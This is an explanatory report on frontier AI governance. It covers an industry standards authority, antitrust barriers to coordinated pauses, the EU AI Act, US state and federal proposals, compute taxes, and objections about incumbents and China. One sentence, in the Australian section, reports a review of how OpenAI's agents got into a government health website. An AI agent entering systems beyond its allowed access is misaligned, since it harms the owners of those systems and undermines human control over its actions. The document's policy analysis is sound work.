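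Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned authority (SAFA) is modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Like SAFA, FINRA is a private body, but the law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI developer expelled from SAFA could carry on as before.

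The three companies originally wanted the government involved. According to 李, the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new oversight. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to limit output as among the most serious violations, and anyone harmed by one can sue for three times their losses. A joint pause could look like such an agreement because it would delay better models for customers.

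Antitrust law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to limit competition, even for the sake of safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that it could not excuse a restraint on the grounds that competition itself was harmful. AI companies defending such an agreement would have to make an argument very close to the society's.

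There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969 the American government accused the main carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem. AI companies could similarly agree on a standard that spared each of them the expense of a better safeguard.

The antitrust risk of cooperation depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a safety method or writing a technical standard is fairly safe. Under American law, courts must weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards bodies against the harm, and damages are limited to actual losses if the participants notify the government. Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

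*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways to organise a pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

1. Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
3. Developers all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

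The second and third raise the antitrust problem most directly because they are agreements between competitors. The first avoids it if the companies really decide separately, but then each has to trust that the others will follow. The fourth also avoids it because companies that obey a federal safety law are not making an agreement with each other. Companies can generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules.

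The Lawfare article proposes that policymakers give safety cooperation clearer legal protection. The Department of Justice could review a specific agreement and say that it does not intend to sue, although this would not stop private lawsuits. Congress could do more by passing an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

An exemption should be narrow enough to keep the companies from using it against customers. It could cover safety tests, incident reports and pauses that an outside body has approved, and exclude agreements on prices, wages or which customers each company serves. It could also expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. Gan thinks the model supports treating research pacing differently from agreements on prices or output, but says the model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. An American exemption would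 not protect the companies from European competition law.

### What does law add?

A law can help a safety method spread by requiring companies to adopt it, checking that they have, or making racing less profitable. Most current laws do a little to require and check adoption, but almost nothing to make racing less profitable.

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest requirements. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can demand documents, test models itself and order a company to withdraw one. The largest fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

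A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the law. It calls for outside evaluation in many cases, and companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the law. The law mainly covers models put on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research can fall outside it. The law also excludes systems built solely for military purposes.

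California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which covers part of the gap in the European rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements, and Illinois's law also requires audits.

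The state laws make a company's own promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. If it finds a promise inconvenient, it can change its framework and publish the reason. Such a law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It could even encourage companies to promise less, since fewer promises would mean fewer legal duties.

The penalties are small too. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The largest European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, but even that might not deter it if it expected the next model to decide the race.

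Congress has considered stronger measures. A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before releasing them, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Another, from Hawley and Dick Durbin, would make it easier to sue AI companies for harm their products cause. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress begins in early January 2027.

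Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law require regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer. These requirements would improve verification, but like the state laws, they would let the companies decide how fast to develop AI.

Australia may go further. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the government's plan to make any frontier company that operates there maintain security controls, undergo independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce the rules. The government announced the plan on 10 November, the same day it published recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website. It has not published a draft law or said which companies the rules would cover.

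The table summarises these measures.

| Measure | Does it require safeguards? | Does it check them? | Does it make racing less profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No, it is voluntary | Yes, but results can stay private | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models on the market | Yes, the Commission can test models | Somewhat, through large fines |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | They mainly enforce a plan that the company writes | Mostly through reports, plus audits in Illinois | Hardly |
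| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | It requires testing before release | Yes, by the government | Yes, if testing delays a release |
| Australian plan | Yes | Yes, by independent evaluators | Unclear until there is a draft law |

Gan's common rule would set a speed for the whole industry, but none of these laws does. A requirement to test before release comes closest, because a company gains less from training a model early if it then has to wait to release it. But the company could still use the model internally while it waited.

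### Changing the price of computing

A government could also influence the race through the price of computing power, for example by taxing it. This would not require inspectors to judge anyone's safety methods. Using their two-company model, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found that a higher price makes identical companies safer only if performance improves faster with computing power than safety does.

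The next table shows what happens when the price doubles. It uses their formulas with the same values as the earlier example, except for the exponents, which measure how quickly performance and safety improve with more computing.

| Exponent for performance | Exponent for safety | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 14.3% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
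| 0.5 | 0.7 | 19.1% | 20.1% |

In each case, the companies buy roughly half as much computing. This makes their systems less powerful, and so easier to keep safe, but it also reduces their safety work. The two effects cancel when the exponents are equal. If safety benefits more from computing, as it might if researchers used AI systems to do most alignment research, a tax would make things worse. The effects are small either way.

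A government could avoid this problem by taxing only the computing used for capability research, but then it would need inspectors again, because companies would have a strong reason to label their work as safety research. For some research, such as work on human feedback, that label would be partly true.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the company gets so far ahead that it has little reason to cut safety. Subsidizing a company that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps too. But subsidizing one that is only slightly more careful often increases the danger, perhaps because it brings the competitors closer together. A government would therefore have to know how much more careful a company is than its rivals.

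### Would common rules protect the leading companies?

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who think that safety rules would mainly protect the companies that already lead. A large company can hire a compliance team more easily than a start-up can. 李 reports fears that SAFA could become a barrier to open-source developers in particular.

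Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. But an exempt company could build a powerful model cheaply by training it on a larger model's outputs. A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to avoid, though someone would have to test the model first.

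Competition and safety may also conflict. In Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. A rule that kept out new competitors might therefore make the world safer while giving the remaining companies higher profits and more power. Polborn's model gives the opposite result for how careful each developer is, so Gan's result only weakly supports limiting competition. It does mean a rule can benefit the leading companies and still reduce risk.

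### Would a slowdown help China?

The other common objection is that American restraint would let Chinese developers catch up. In Gan's model, the best common rule delays the end of the takeoff period by 51 months, and the limited version delays it by 12. If Chinese developers did not slow down, either delay would be long enough for them to close the average American lead of about seven months.

If the leading American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow somewhat too, because they learn from American models and sometimes train on their outputs. Tighter controls on advanced chips could also lengthen the American lead, giving American developers more time to slow down. But the controls might make China less willing to cooperate, and they wouldn't affect models that are already available to download.

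The objection is much weaker for measures that barely slow a developer, such as cheap misuse filters, incident reports and outside evaluations. Someone who worries about China could therefore support nearly all the laws described above and still oppose a common limit on the speed of development.

A longer slowdown would need China's participation. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on superintelligence. The channel and dialogue could help each side learn what the other considers dangerous, but neither is an agreement to limit development. To rely on such an agreement, each government would need to be able to detect secret training in the other's territory, which six evaluators with company laptops could not do.

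### Would the rules go out of date?

A law that requires a particular safety method could lock in a bad one. If a government had required Anthropic's first misuse filter in 2025, companies might still be running it instead of its much cheaper successor. They would also have had less reason to look for a better filter, since they couldn't have used it until the law changed.

Governments can instead require a result and let each company choose its method. This suits misuse filters fairly well because testers can attack them and count the failures. It works less well for alignment because nobody has a reliable test of whether a much more capable model would pursue its developer's goals. Without one, a company could meet the requirement with an optimistic risk assessment, as Redwood Research fears.

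As a middle course, a law could set the general duty and let a technical body update the details. The European code of practice partly works this way, and SAFA could do the same in the United States if a law required developers to follow its standards. The companies that wrote the standards would then influence their own regulation, so the government would need enough technical staff to reject weak standards. According to ETV Bharat, people in the industry already doubt that CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the most complex models.
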